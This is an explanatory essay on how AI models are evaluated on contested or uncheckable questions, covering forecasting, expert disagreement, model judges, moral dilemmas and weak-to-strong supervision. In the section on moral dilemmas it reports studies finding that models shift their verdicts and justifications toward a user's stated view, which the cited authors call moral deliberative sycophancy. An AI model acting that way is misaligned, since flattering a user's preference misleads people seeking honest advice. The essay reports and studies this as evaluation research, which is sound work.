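Biology has had a similar dispute. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover an enzyme system, and a research group in Copenhagen then described its own earlier work on it. A laboratory experiment can show that an enzyme works as claimed, but not who had the idea. To judge Claude's share, outsiders would need to know what the researchers had already found and how much of it Claude had been given before making its proposal.

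### Questions that later events settle

Forecasting almost completely avoids the problem of leaked solutions. If a model predicts today who will win an election next spring, no document can contain the result yet, and anyone can check the prediction after the election. Tests on past events are less safe, even when the events happened after the model's training data ended, because a search engine may return a page written after the result.

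One common way to grade forecasts is the Brier score,

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% will score 0.21 on average, and one who says 80% will score 0.22. Nobody can improve their average score by stating a probability they don't believe.

An AI system has won a season of the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament in which people and programs predict the same events. At least one system is therefore comparable to skilled human forecasters, but a single tournament is a noisy measurement. If the two forecasters above answered 50 independent questions of the same kind, the worse one would come out ahead about 22% of the time. It would take around 340 questions for the expected gap between them to reach twice its standard error. With many entrants, the winner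 is likely to have been lucky as well as good, so several strong seasons in a row would be better evidence of skill than a single first place.

A forecasting system can also do well by staying close to human forecasts, if it can see betting odds or the average forecast of other participants. A test of what the system adds would have to hide those numbers or score only its improvement on them.

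## Scoring models where experts disagree

Many test designers ask several people each question, treat the most common answer as correct, and give a model a mark for matching it. This works well when nearly everyone agrees. When they don't, a model can lose the mark for a minority answer that good experts would defend, or gain it by repeating a common error. In 1975, a panel of doctors would probably have voted for the mistaken explanation of stomach ulcers, and a model that repeated it would have earned full marks.

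### Six experts against four

Suppose ten experts answer a yes-or-no question, and six say yes. Four models each predict the share of experts who will say yes. One way to score the models is to count a prediction above 50% as a yes and compare it with the majority answer. Another is to measure the distance between the predicted share and the actual share, 60%, with a smaller distance being better. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses this distance.

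| Predicted share saying yes | Mark against the majority | Distance from the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 1 | 0 |
| 45% | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.60 |

The majority mark is the same for predictions of 100% and 60%, although a prediction of 100% shows no disagreement among the experts. A prediction of 45% gets no credit, even though it is much closer to the experts' split than 100% is.

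The majority also depends on who was on the panel. If 60% of all experts in the field would say yes, a new panel of ten would split evenly about 20% of the time and vote no about 17% of the time.

A split like this also makes it hard to interpret how often a model agrees with experts. Of the 45 possible pairs of the ten experts, 21 (47%) agree. A model that always gives the majority answer agrees with 60% of the experts, so it can agree with experts more often than they agree with one another, even if it has no more expertise than any of them.

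Scoring the predicted split also has a weakness, because it rewards a model for predicting experts' opinions, whether or not the experts are right. A model that perfectly predicted the doctors' vote of 1975 would have a distance of zero but could still be wrong about ulcers.

### Four causes of the same split

How to score a model when experts disagree depends on why they disagree. Suppose the ten experts are doctors judging whether a chatbot gave acceptable advice to the parent of a feverish child.

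- **Careless labels.** Some doctors misread the advice. Their votes are mistakes, so the testers should correct or remove them before scoring anything.
- **An ambiguous question.** Some doctors take "acceptable" to mean safe, and others take it to mean complete. The testers should reword the question or accept any answer that is right under a reasonable reading.
- **Missing evidence.** The parent never gave the child's age, and the doctors assumed different ages. A good reply asks for the age or explains how the advice depends on it, so the scoring should reward that.
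- **Different values.** The doctors agree on the size of the risk but not on whether it justifies a night in hospital. More information won't settle this, and neither will a vote. Testers can score how well a model predicts the split or how fairly it presents both positions, but they have no basis for marking one side wrong. Many moral dilemmas are of this kind.

Counting votes can't separate these causes, but asking annotators for their reasons can help. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes VariErr, a dataset in which four annotators explained each of their labels and then judged whether each explanation was valid. If even the annotator who gave a label later rejects their own explanation for it, the label was probably a mistake. If the others accept the explanation although they chose a different label, the disagreement is probably real.

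### Predicting the spread of answers

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) ran an early test of whether such splits last, in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items from existing tests. For most items, people read a short context and decide whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. An entry test and hidden items with known answers kept out careless workers.

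Some splits disappeared with new annotators. Three of the five original annotators had accepted that a woman wearing headphones was listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose "neither". People still divided 50–50 on whether someone gliding under a huge parachute was "falling to safety". For two of the three sets, the researchers had chosen items on which only three of the five original annotators agreed. The majority answer changed for 25% of the items in one of these sets and 32% in the other.

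The models of 2020 were about 90% accurate on the items people agreed on most and about 50% accurate on those they agreed on least. On one set of items, the models' probabilities were no closer to the distribution of human answers than equal probabilities for every answer would have been. The answers of a second group of 100 people came much closer, so the distribution was stable enough to predict.

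Since 2021, a series of competitions called Learning With Disagreements has used the spread of answers as the target. In the 2025 round, which Leonardelli and colleagues organized, systems predicted either the distribution of answers or each annotator's answer. On a test of irony in nine languages, the best system's predicted share of answers was off by about 21 percentage points on average, while always predicting the most common distribution was off by about 26. The best system also got 29% of individual answers wrong, compared with 32% for always choosing the most common label.

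Systems did much better on 500 pairs of questions for which the same four people had rated the similarity and explained their ratings. On the 11-point scale, the best system's average distance from the spread of human ratings was 1.0 points, compared with 3.2 for the simple baseline. The most successful systems learned from each annotator's earlier answers. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test whether a system can predict the answers of people it has no data on.

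Ni and colleagues tested language models without that kind of training, on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. Asking a model directly for the percentage worked better than sampling ten answers and counting them. On contested items, reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series beat comparable conventional models in only 18% of comparisons. The researchers suspect the cause is training on problems with a single right answer. In a sample of outputs they read, the reasoning models usually assumed everyone would apply the labelling guidelines in the same way.

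On every contested item, the minority was between a third and a half of the annotators. Always predicting 50% would therefore have been wrong by at most 17 points, whereas the reasoning models were wrong by 22 to 26 points on average when the prompt contained no examples. This comparison favors the constant prediction a little, because the prompts didn't identify these items as contested. But two much smaller models, trained on thousands of human labels, did better than the best large model on most of the datasets.

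Those large models date from early 2025 or before, but later work has similar findings. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that larger models were more confident than smaller ones and further from human annotations. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites a study by Kulmizev and colleagues in which the spread of models' labels partly matched human disagreement. Most of this research used ordinary annotators, though, and experts may disagree for different reasons.

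### How often doctors agree

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, scores medical answers against criteria that doctors wrote. Doctors also judged whether a large sample of answers met individual criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 of these verdicts. Counting each answer judged on one criterion as a case, the doctors disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

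Almost every case had exactly two graders. When the two doctors disagreed, an automated grader could match only one of them, so even a perfect one could match only about 89% of the individual verdicts. A grader that matched 85% would be close to this limit and would agree with doctors more often than they agree with one another.

When doctors grade a model's answers, the average score is more reliable than any single verdict. If a different doctor grades each of 1,000 cases, the choice of doctors alone gives the score a standard error of about one percentage point. A lead of one or two points over another model could therefore come from the choice of doctors, but a lead of ten is very unlikely to. Differences in the doctors' general strictness mattered little, since the doctor's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts.

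A separate group process had already labelled many of the prompts by type of uncertainty, which allowed Borgohain and Mariathas to compare causes.

| Type of uncertainty in the prompt | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing information or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference, perhaps because doctors who don't know the answer can still agree that a good reply should admit the uncertainty. Testers could avoid some disagreement by adding the missing details, but these labels explained only about 3% of the variation. Much of the rest could come from individual doctors grading inconsistently, which is impossible to measure here because no doctor graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite an earlier study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who looked again at borderline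 samples repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Later benchmarks still use criteria written by doctors. HealthBench Professional uses them for 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). *ClinConsensus* (2026), which tests Chinese medical models, found substantial but uneven agreement between two independent groups of doctors. Some of the least consistent verdicts were on answers that were broadly plausible but left out details such as when to seek emergency care.

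### EuroExec and the author's checklist

Business decisions rarely have a single right answer, so *EuroExec*, a benchmark published in August by Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), lets experts define what a good answer must contain. Forty-seven experts in finance, marketing, business and product management wrote 413 questions based on cases they knew. Each question has a checklist of five to ten requirements. In one question, the head of a German grocery chain asks whether to open 300 stores in Italy, enter a joint venture there, or invest at home and run a small Italian trial. The checklist includes a comparison of labour costs with and without the expansion.

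Two experts graded each answer without knowing which model had written it. They rated its general quality from 1 to 5, went through the checklist, and ranked all the answers. An answer counted as solving the task if its average rating was at least 3 and it met at least 60% of the checklist. For 33 of the questions, the authors wrote their own answers, which other experts graded the same way.

| Answers from | Solved, all 413 questions | Solved, 33 questions | Average rating, 33 questions | Checklist met, 33 questions |
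|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 92.4% | 4.33 | 94.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.9% | 39.4% | 4.04 | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 33.3% | 3.80 | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 21.2% | 3.62 | 46.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 24.2% | 3.50 | 45.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 12.1% | 3.16 | 37.8% |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 13.6% | 3.05 | 36.9% |

The fair comparison is on the 33 shared questions, where the experts solved 92.4% and the best model 39.4%. But the design favoured the experts, who had written the checklists themselves and so could be expected to meet almost all of the requirements. They had also revised each question and checklist, over about 30 attempts on average, until a smaller model met no more than 60% of the requirements. On general quality, the best model was only 0.29 points behind.

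The rankings are stronger evidence that the experts' answers were better. Graders ranked the human answer first 74% of the time and Fable 5's first 9% of the time. But the same graders also filled in the checklists, and doing so may have influenced their preferences. The models also worked from a single prompt, without tools or files.

The graders agreed more on the checklists than on general quality, with correlations between two graders of 0.52 and 0.29. For one answer to the grocery question, one grader rated the plan's practicality 5 and the other rated it 2, but they found that it met 2 and 1.5 of the eight requirements. A checklist makes grading more consistent because its author has already decided what matters. Another executive might have listed different requirements, and a model that met those could still fail this checklist.

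### Model judges and Cohen's kappa

Expert grading for EuroExec took more than 4,000 hours, so Arnal and colleagues also tried DeepSeek V4-Pro as a judge. They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was about 0.5 between DeepSeek and individual experts, but 0.34 to 0.43 between two experts. A judge can agree with individual experts more than they agree with each other by staying close to the consensus, as in the six-to-four example. DeepSeek also exaggerated the differences between models, rating Fable 5 at 4.54 where the experts gave 4.14, and Mistral Large at 2.72 where they gave 3.04.

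Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is, as it did with UQ's validators. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses the label "correct". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no higher than chance.

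In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) used kappa to test judges on 755 questions about perovskite solar cells. They computed the correct answers from 45,441 records of real devices. Six systems answered every question, and 20.4% of the 4,530 answers were correct.

Without seeing the correct answers, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 23.0% of the answers and gave the right verdict on 84.9%. By chance, the model's verdict and the right verdict would both be "correct" on 0.204 × 0.230 = 4.7% of answers and both be "wrong" on 0.796 × 0.770 = 61.3%, so chance agreement (pₑ) is 66%. Kappa is then (0.849 − 0.66) / 0.34, or about 0.56. A judge that rejected everything would be right 79.6% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

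| Judge | Kappa with correct answer | Kappa with retrieved material | Kappa with question and answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.982 | 0.576 | 0.557 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.673 | 0.226 | 0.087 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.621 | 0.248 | 0.112 |

A judge that has the correct answer only has to compare it with the answer being scored. Without the correct answer, Opus 5.5 rejected 31% of the right answers and accepted 11% of the wrong ones. Retrieved passages hardly helped, because eight passages can't confirm a median taken from hundreds of papers. It accepted wrong answers most often from the system that queried a database (47%). When it could read the queries and their results, it caught some errors, such as a mean used in place of a median, but still accepted 26% of that system's wrong answers.

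Opus 5.5 was the only frontier judge in the study, and Han and colleagues have not released the questions or verdicts, so outsiders can't easily check the result. Other studies differ on whether better criteria make up for a missing answer key. *RubricsTree* (2026), which tested its own method, reports that splitting broad criteria into simple yes-or-no questions raised a model judge's agreement with six health experts from a kappa of 0.431 to 0.787. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clearer criteria made model judges agree more with one another but not with people.

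Every question in the solar-cell study had a correct factual answer, which the researchers could give to the judge or withhold. When experts disagree about values, there is no such answer, and kappa can only measure how well a judge agrees with particular people. Agreement may be low even between experts. In field trials that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, clinicians using the same written criteria had a kappa of only 0.28 for diagnoses of major depression.

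## Moral and philosophical questions

Suppose someone buying supplies for a charity event can afford only goods made in sweatshops, and asks a model whether to buy them. Testers can't mark "yes" or "no" as correct, but they can measure whether the model's advice stays the same when only the form of the question changes (consistency), whether its arguments are sound (quality), whether its answer covers the workers as well as the charity (coverage), and whether it presents the positions that thoughtful people hold (range).

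These all differ from predicting what people would say. A model could correctly predict that 70% of shoppers would buy the goods, but the majority could still be wrong, as with the doctors' vote on ulcers. To reason well about a case, a model has to find the relevant considerations and work out what follows from them, even when the conclusion is unpopular.

Coverage is fairly easy to grade, since testers can use a checklist, as EuroExec did for business advice. MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas published in 2025, grades the reasoning that models write for their answers. But a dilemma often has several defensible answers, and a model might argue well for one of them and equally well for the opposite if the user seemed to prefer it. Testers can detect this only by asking about the same dilemma more than once.

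### Sixty conversations about each dilemma

Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, did this with 200 dilemmas from MoReBench. Half come from everyday life, and half are choices that an AI agent might face. Each dilemma has one reason for an action and one reason against it. A script plays the user, and the model answers freely at every turn until the user finally asks, "So what do I do?" The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, varied four things:

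- the order of the two reasons (two versions)
- whether the user gives both reasons in one message or spreads them over two (two versions)
- whether the user states no view, leans towards the action or leans against it (three versions)
- whether the user later adds nothing, a remark about the weather, a relevant new constraint, or either of these additions in capital letters (five versions)

That makes 60 conversations per dilemma, or 48,000 across the four models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded every reply, including its own, from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it"). In a sample, its grade exactly matched a human grade 86% of the time, compared with 94% for two people.

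The models correctly ignored the weather and the capital letters, and they responded to relevant constraints. In one conversation, a guest at a resort asked whether to expose its managers for exploiting local people, and Claude advised doing so. The guest then added that armed guards would search every device before the ferry left in two hours. Claude advised the guest to stay safe, memorize the details and report them from home.

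The models did worse when only the form of the conversation changed. Swapping the order of the two reasons reversed the recommendation in 13–22% of cases, depending on the model. Splitting the reasons across two messages reversed it in 10–24%. When the reasons arrived in separate messages, the models tended to side with the last one. Within a single message, the order made little difference on average.

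The user's stated view had a smaller effect. It moved the final grades of GPT-5.4 Pro and the two Gemini models towards that view by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points, or 2% to 6.5% of the scale's two-point range. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift. Single cases moved by as much as 1.5 points, so an average of 0.13 could come from a slight shift in every case or a very large one in about one case in twelve.

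After a user stated a view, the models' replies also contained more language justifying it, especially in the next reply. Tennant and colleagues call this moral deliberative sycophancy, meaning that a model adjusts both its verdict and its reasons to what the user prefers.

Some of the reversals may be small, because a reply that moves slightly across the midpoint of the scale counts as a reversal, and evenly balanced dilemmas should produce many replies near the midpoint. Cost also limited the researchers to one run of each conversation, so they could not measure how often a model reverses itself when nothing changes. Random variation can't explain the whole effect, though, because it would favour the earlier reason as often as the later one. The researchers also suggest that a user who brings up a new reason after hearing the model's advice may be hinting at what they want to do, in which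 case part of the order effect is an effect of the user's view.

Whether that view should count depends on the dilemma. The shopper's preference doesn't make sweatshop goods any more acceptable. But in another dilemma, a couple asks whether to use a surrogate mother, and their feelings about it surely matter.

### What a reversal proves

Two conversations that contain the same reasons should get the same verdict. If one verdict is right and the opposite one is wrong, a model that gives both has made a mistake, and a tester can detect it without knowing which verdict is right. A model that reverses itself in 22% of such pairs must therefore be wrong in at least 11% of the conversations. Tennant and colleagues compare such a model to one that gives 4 for 3 + 1 but 5 for 1 + 3.

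The argument is weaker if both options are acceptable, as they may be in a close dilemma, because then neither verdict is wrong. But if the model gave one user firm advice to buy the goods and another firm advice not to, it still misled them both, because the accurate answer was that either choice is defensible.

Consistent answers do not prove that a model gives good advice. A program that answers "don't do it" to every question never reverses itself, and a model with a fixed prejudice gives the same bad advice in every version of a question. Adding relevant constraints would reveal that the program ignores them, but it would not show how much a good adviser should change its answer. In the AI-agent dilemmas, Claude's answers shifted by only 0.15 points on average when a new constraint favoured the action. This could reflect stubbornness or sensible caution about arguments for letting an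 AI system take risks, and someone would have to assess those arguments to find out which.

### Rating arguments instead of verdicts

People who disagree about a conclusion can often agree on the strengths and weaknesses of an argument for or against it. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of utilitarianism, the theory that the best action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. One objection is that the theory has problems if the amounts of well-being are infinite. Another is that it can approve of harming one person to save several, which many people find wrong. The objection about infinity is harder to dispute but less central to the theory than the one about harm. A utilitarian and an opponent could accept both assessments.

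The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, AI safety and politics. Models wrote about half of the critiques. Human experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales.

One of the texts contains an argument that supposedly derives an "ought" from an "is", or a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The table compares three experts' ratings of this critique with Claude Opus 4's ratings.

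| Scale | What it measures | Experts | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the text depends on the point under attack | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Strength | How well the attack succeeds | 0.00–0.10 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true | 0.00–0.20 | 1.0 |
| Clarity | How unambiguous the critique is | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Dead weight | How much of it is beside the point | 0.00 | 0.0 |
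| Single issue | How far it keeps to one objection | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Overall | General quality | 0.00–0.05 | 0.9 |

The critique fails because the first premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and she could believe it even if it were false. The moral claim comes from the second premise, that all her beliefs are true, including the moral ones. The experts gave an overall score between 0.95 and 1.00 to a critique that made this point.

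To compare models, Cooper and colleagues checked whether each model ranked critiques of the same text in the same order as Emery Cooper, the main rater. When a model ordered a pair wrongly, its loss was the difference between the two human ratings, so reversing critiques rated 0.9 and 0.1 gave a loss of 0.8, while reversing critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 gave a loss of only 0.02. The average loss was 0.080 for GPT-5, 0.090 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.146 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Since random ratings get half of all pairs wrong, GPT-5 got about 23% wrong when pairs are weighted by the difference between their human ratings.

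Models with greater general ability were usually better at judging arguments, but extended reasoning typically made little difference. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's loss from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, both small changes compared with the margin of error. Prompts with worked examples got models to examine the critiques more thoroughly, which prevented some mistakes like the one about Aunt Dahlia.

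All these models date from August 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. A model could also score well by recognizing writing style instead of following the arguments, because model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak and the researchers' long ones are almost always strong.

### How far the raters agree

Cooper gave 946 of the 1,458 ratings, so the ranking of models measures agreement with one person. To find out how much this matters, the researchers calculated the average gap between two sets of ratings across the scales, with half the weight on the overall score. On 209 critiques that Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld both rated, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139, and GPT-5's by 0.208. Two other raters were also closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was.

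In a separate test, four people rated 52 critiques, and two more rated some of them. They then discussed their ratings for seven to eight hours, with instructions to change a rating only in response to an argument, not just because others disagreed. Each person's ratings differed from the final group average by 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and by 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's ratings differed from it by 0.169. This comparison favours the people, because the average includes their own ratings and GPT-5 took no part in the discussion.

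Most large disagreements arose because raters read a text differently or expected different amounts of detail from a critique. Some were slips. When Cooper rechecked her ratings before the discussion, their distance from the eventual average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. In one case, raters who held opposite views about a critique's conclusion still largely agreed on how strong the critique was.

Three large disagreements remained. One was about how convincing a thought experiment was. Rating such an argument runs into the original problem again, because people's intuitions about thought experiments often determine which conclusion they accept. The raters were also a handful of people connected with one project, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

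### Simulated philosophers

A model that judges arguments well could still describe philosophers' beliefs inaccurately. Researchers have tested this with silicon sampling, in which a model answers a questionnaire as if it were a particular person.

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, had GPT-3.5 imitate 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science who had taken a survey on scientific realism, the view that successful science describes the world as it really is. They had rated 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 to 100. The prompts gave a few facts about each physicist's career. For each philosopher, the prompts gave their position in the debate, which made the philosophers easier to imitate.

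The average rating of a statement by the imitations differed from the human average by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. But a model can match a group's average without reproducing the disagreement within the group. If half of a group rates a statement 10 and the other half rates it 90, a model that always answers 50 matches the average with a rating nobody gave. The imitations showed a milder version of this problem. Their ratings clustered around their average, while people's ratings were spread out evenly or piled up towards one end of the scale. The standard deviation was 12 to 15 points smaller for the imitations.

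Pizzochero and Dellaferrera also found the imitations more coherent than the people. However, their coherence score rises as a respondent's ratings become less scattered, so bland answers may explain part of the difference. For example, someone who rated every statement 50 would get the top score without holding any position.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the narrowing also appears in later work. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt had seven models imitate 277 professional philosophers and compared their answers to 100 questions from across philosophy. They coded answers from 0 for "reject" to 1 for "accept". The variance, a measure of disagreement, was 0.071 among the philosophers and between 0.020 and 0.040 among the imitations, so the philosophers' variance was 1.8 to 3.6 times as high.

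The models' imitations of philosophers also followed stereotypes. In the real data, specialists in ancient philosophy were only 1.9 percentage points more likely than other philosophers to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason, a difference that chance could explain. In the models' answers, the difference was 69 points on average. An effect that large would very likely have shown up in the real sample of 277 philosophers, though a modest one might not have.

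The way models generate answers may be partly responsible. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model can describe a spread of answers correctly and still give the same answer nearly every time. With simulated survey respondents, 57% of respondent-question pairs produced the same answer in all 50 attempts. A simulated respondent defined by a few details stands for everyone who fits them, and those people disagree, so its answers should vary even though a single real person would often repeat an answer.

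Models also understate the variety of human opinion outside philosophy. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) compared answers about abortion in an American survey with simulations by GPT-4 and a large Llama model. In the survey, 40% of demographic groups had more than 95% of their members giving the same answer. In the simulations, 80% did. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviewed 21 simulation papers, and most of those that checked for variation had found less than in human groups. It therefore makes sense to learn the range of opinion on a question by asking a model to estimate percentages, which also worked better for Ni and colleagues, or by consulting a survey of real people.

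### The river of time

In silicon sampling, models imitate people. Models might also give similar answers when nobody asks them to imitate anyone. If so, asking several models for a second opinion would add little. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues called this convergence an "Artificial Hivemind". In their best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers fell into two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver.

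*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined this evidence. Of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models, 90% included a river and only 3% included weaving. In the paper's own sample from 15 newer models, 80% of answers included a river. The answers therefore had one dominant idea and many rare ones, rather than the two clusters originally described, but they still don't look very diverse.

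Schaeffer and colleagues' more important objection is to the measurements. Jiang and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers and compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated texts. They treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Their baseline was the similarity between answers to different prompts, which had a median of about 0.11. But any two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format, even if they express different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared only answers of that kind, the median was about 0.7, and 20–32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8.

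In the original study, 61% of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. That is still two to three times as many, so some convergence remains after the correction. Neither study has a human baseline, so it is unknown whether people would converge less. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and people might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

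They also found that the prompt matters. When they asked for a metaphor from a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas did not clearly rise.

This dispute is about creative writing, so it doesn't show whether models converge on philosophical positions. Shi and Haupt's result includes a human baseline, which the metaphor result lacks, but it concerns imitation. A more direct test would be to ask many models and many philosophers the same open question, then compare their positions and arguments.

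### The newspaper columnist

Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* describes two studies in which people judged moral advice from a language model and from Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times Magazine. Christian Terwiesch and colleagues asked students, ethics experts and 100 people online to judge advice from Appiah and GPT-4, and found "no significant difference" in the perceived value of the two. In the other study, by Danica Dillion and colleagues, 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

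According to Terwiesch, GPT-4's training data included many of Appiah's earlier columns but not the dilemmas in the test. The model could therefore imitate his style but couldn't reproduce his answers. The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two sets of advice were equally good, since a study can be too small or too noisy to detect a real gap.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, objected to relying on casual online raters. Someone reading quickly may reject an answer that Appiah reached after long thought. Terwiesch's study partly meets this objection because it used ethics experts, but Dillion's more favourable result came from online raters alone.

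Reader preference can show that people find advice clear, considerate and convincing. These qualities are useful, since people rarely follow advice they find confusing or cold, but they also make bad advice attractive. Terwiesch himself told Scientific American that the appeal of a model's advice is hard to separate from its delivery, and that a persuasive adviser can convince people the advice is good. Newer models will probably get higher ratings than GPT-4o did, but it will be just as unclear whether those ratings reflect the advice or its delivery.

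The raters in these studies judged advice given to somebody else. In ordinary use, people usually rate answers to their own questions, and they may prefer a model that supports what they already wanted to do. Their ratings could then reward a model for shifting towards the user's view, which Tennant and colleagues count as a fault. A better comparison would put Appiah's advice and the model's into the same style, then have experts rate the arguments on separate scales, as Cooper and colleagues did.

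## Whether training on checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones

Suppose experts label 1,000 questions and get 900 right. Training on these labels would favour a model that learned to predict what the experts would say over one that learned to give true answers, because the first would match all 1,000 labels and the second only 900. The two models differ only where the experts are wrong, and nobody knows where that is on unsettled questions.

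Developers would like to train a model on questions with known answers and then rely on it for questions without them. To test whether this could work, researchers have trained models on flawed labels, on easier questions, and on labels the models generated themselves.

### A weak supervisor and a strong student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know what happens when people supervise a model that is more capable than they are. No such model was available, so this OpenAI team, which included Sutskever, had a small model supervise a large one. They fine-tuned the small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and fine-tuned a larger model from the GPT-4 family on those labels, mistakes included. They also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels to find its ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

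(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or three-quarters of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

Students almost always did better than their supervisors, but by very different amounts.

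| Task | Gap recovered with plain fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | More than 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confidence, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap in size |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps in size | Going through models of intermediate size |
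| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the answers, which added 10–20 points |

The researchers' explanation is that the large model already learned much of what the task requires during pre-training, so the labels mainly have to indicate which task to do. The confidence method builds on this idea by rewarding the student for keeping its confident predictions when a label contradicts them. Larger students also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them.

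Students still copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. On the preference task, when the supervisor was much smaller than the student, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student fitted the labels more closely. On the language questions, stopping training at the best moment would have recovered another 15 points of the gap, but finding that moment requires the correct answers.

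Burns and colleagues give two reasons why human supervision of a more capable model could go worse than their experiment. Such a model will have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it may easily predict human mistakes, whereas GPT-4 had no comparable training in imitating small models. The pre-training text also contained people doing tasks like the ones in the experiment, which probably made the stronger model's knowledge easier to bring out, but no text shows people doing what only a superhuman model can do.

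### What later work added

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error. These bounds imply that the supervisor has to be reasonably accurate and well calibrated, and that training the student for too long on the supervisor's labels does harm. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the strong model to determine when the weak labels are needed. This helped in all of the paper's experiments, but the strong and weak models differed only in size. Future models may also differ from their supervisors in how they reason and plan.

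The largest reported improvement came from AI agents. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter student model with a half-billion-parameter supervisor. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods on a chat preference task and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% after five days and about $18,000 of computing.

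One of their methods estimates how reliable each weak label is and combines it with the strong model's own opinion using Bayes' rule. Suppose the supervisor prefers answer A in a kind of case where it is right 70% of the time, while the strong model gives A only a 20% chance. The probability of A is then

0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 37%

so the student trains on a label that leans towards B.

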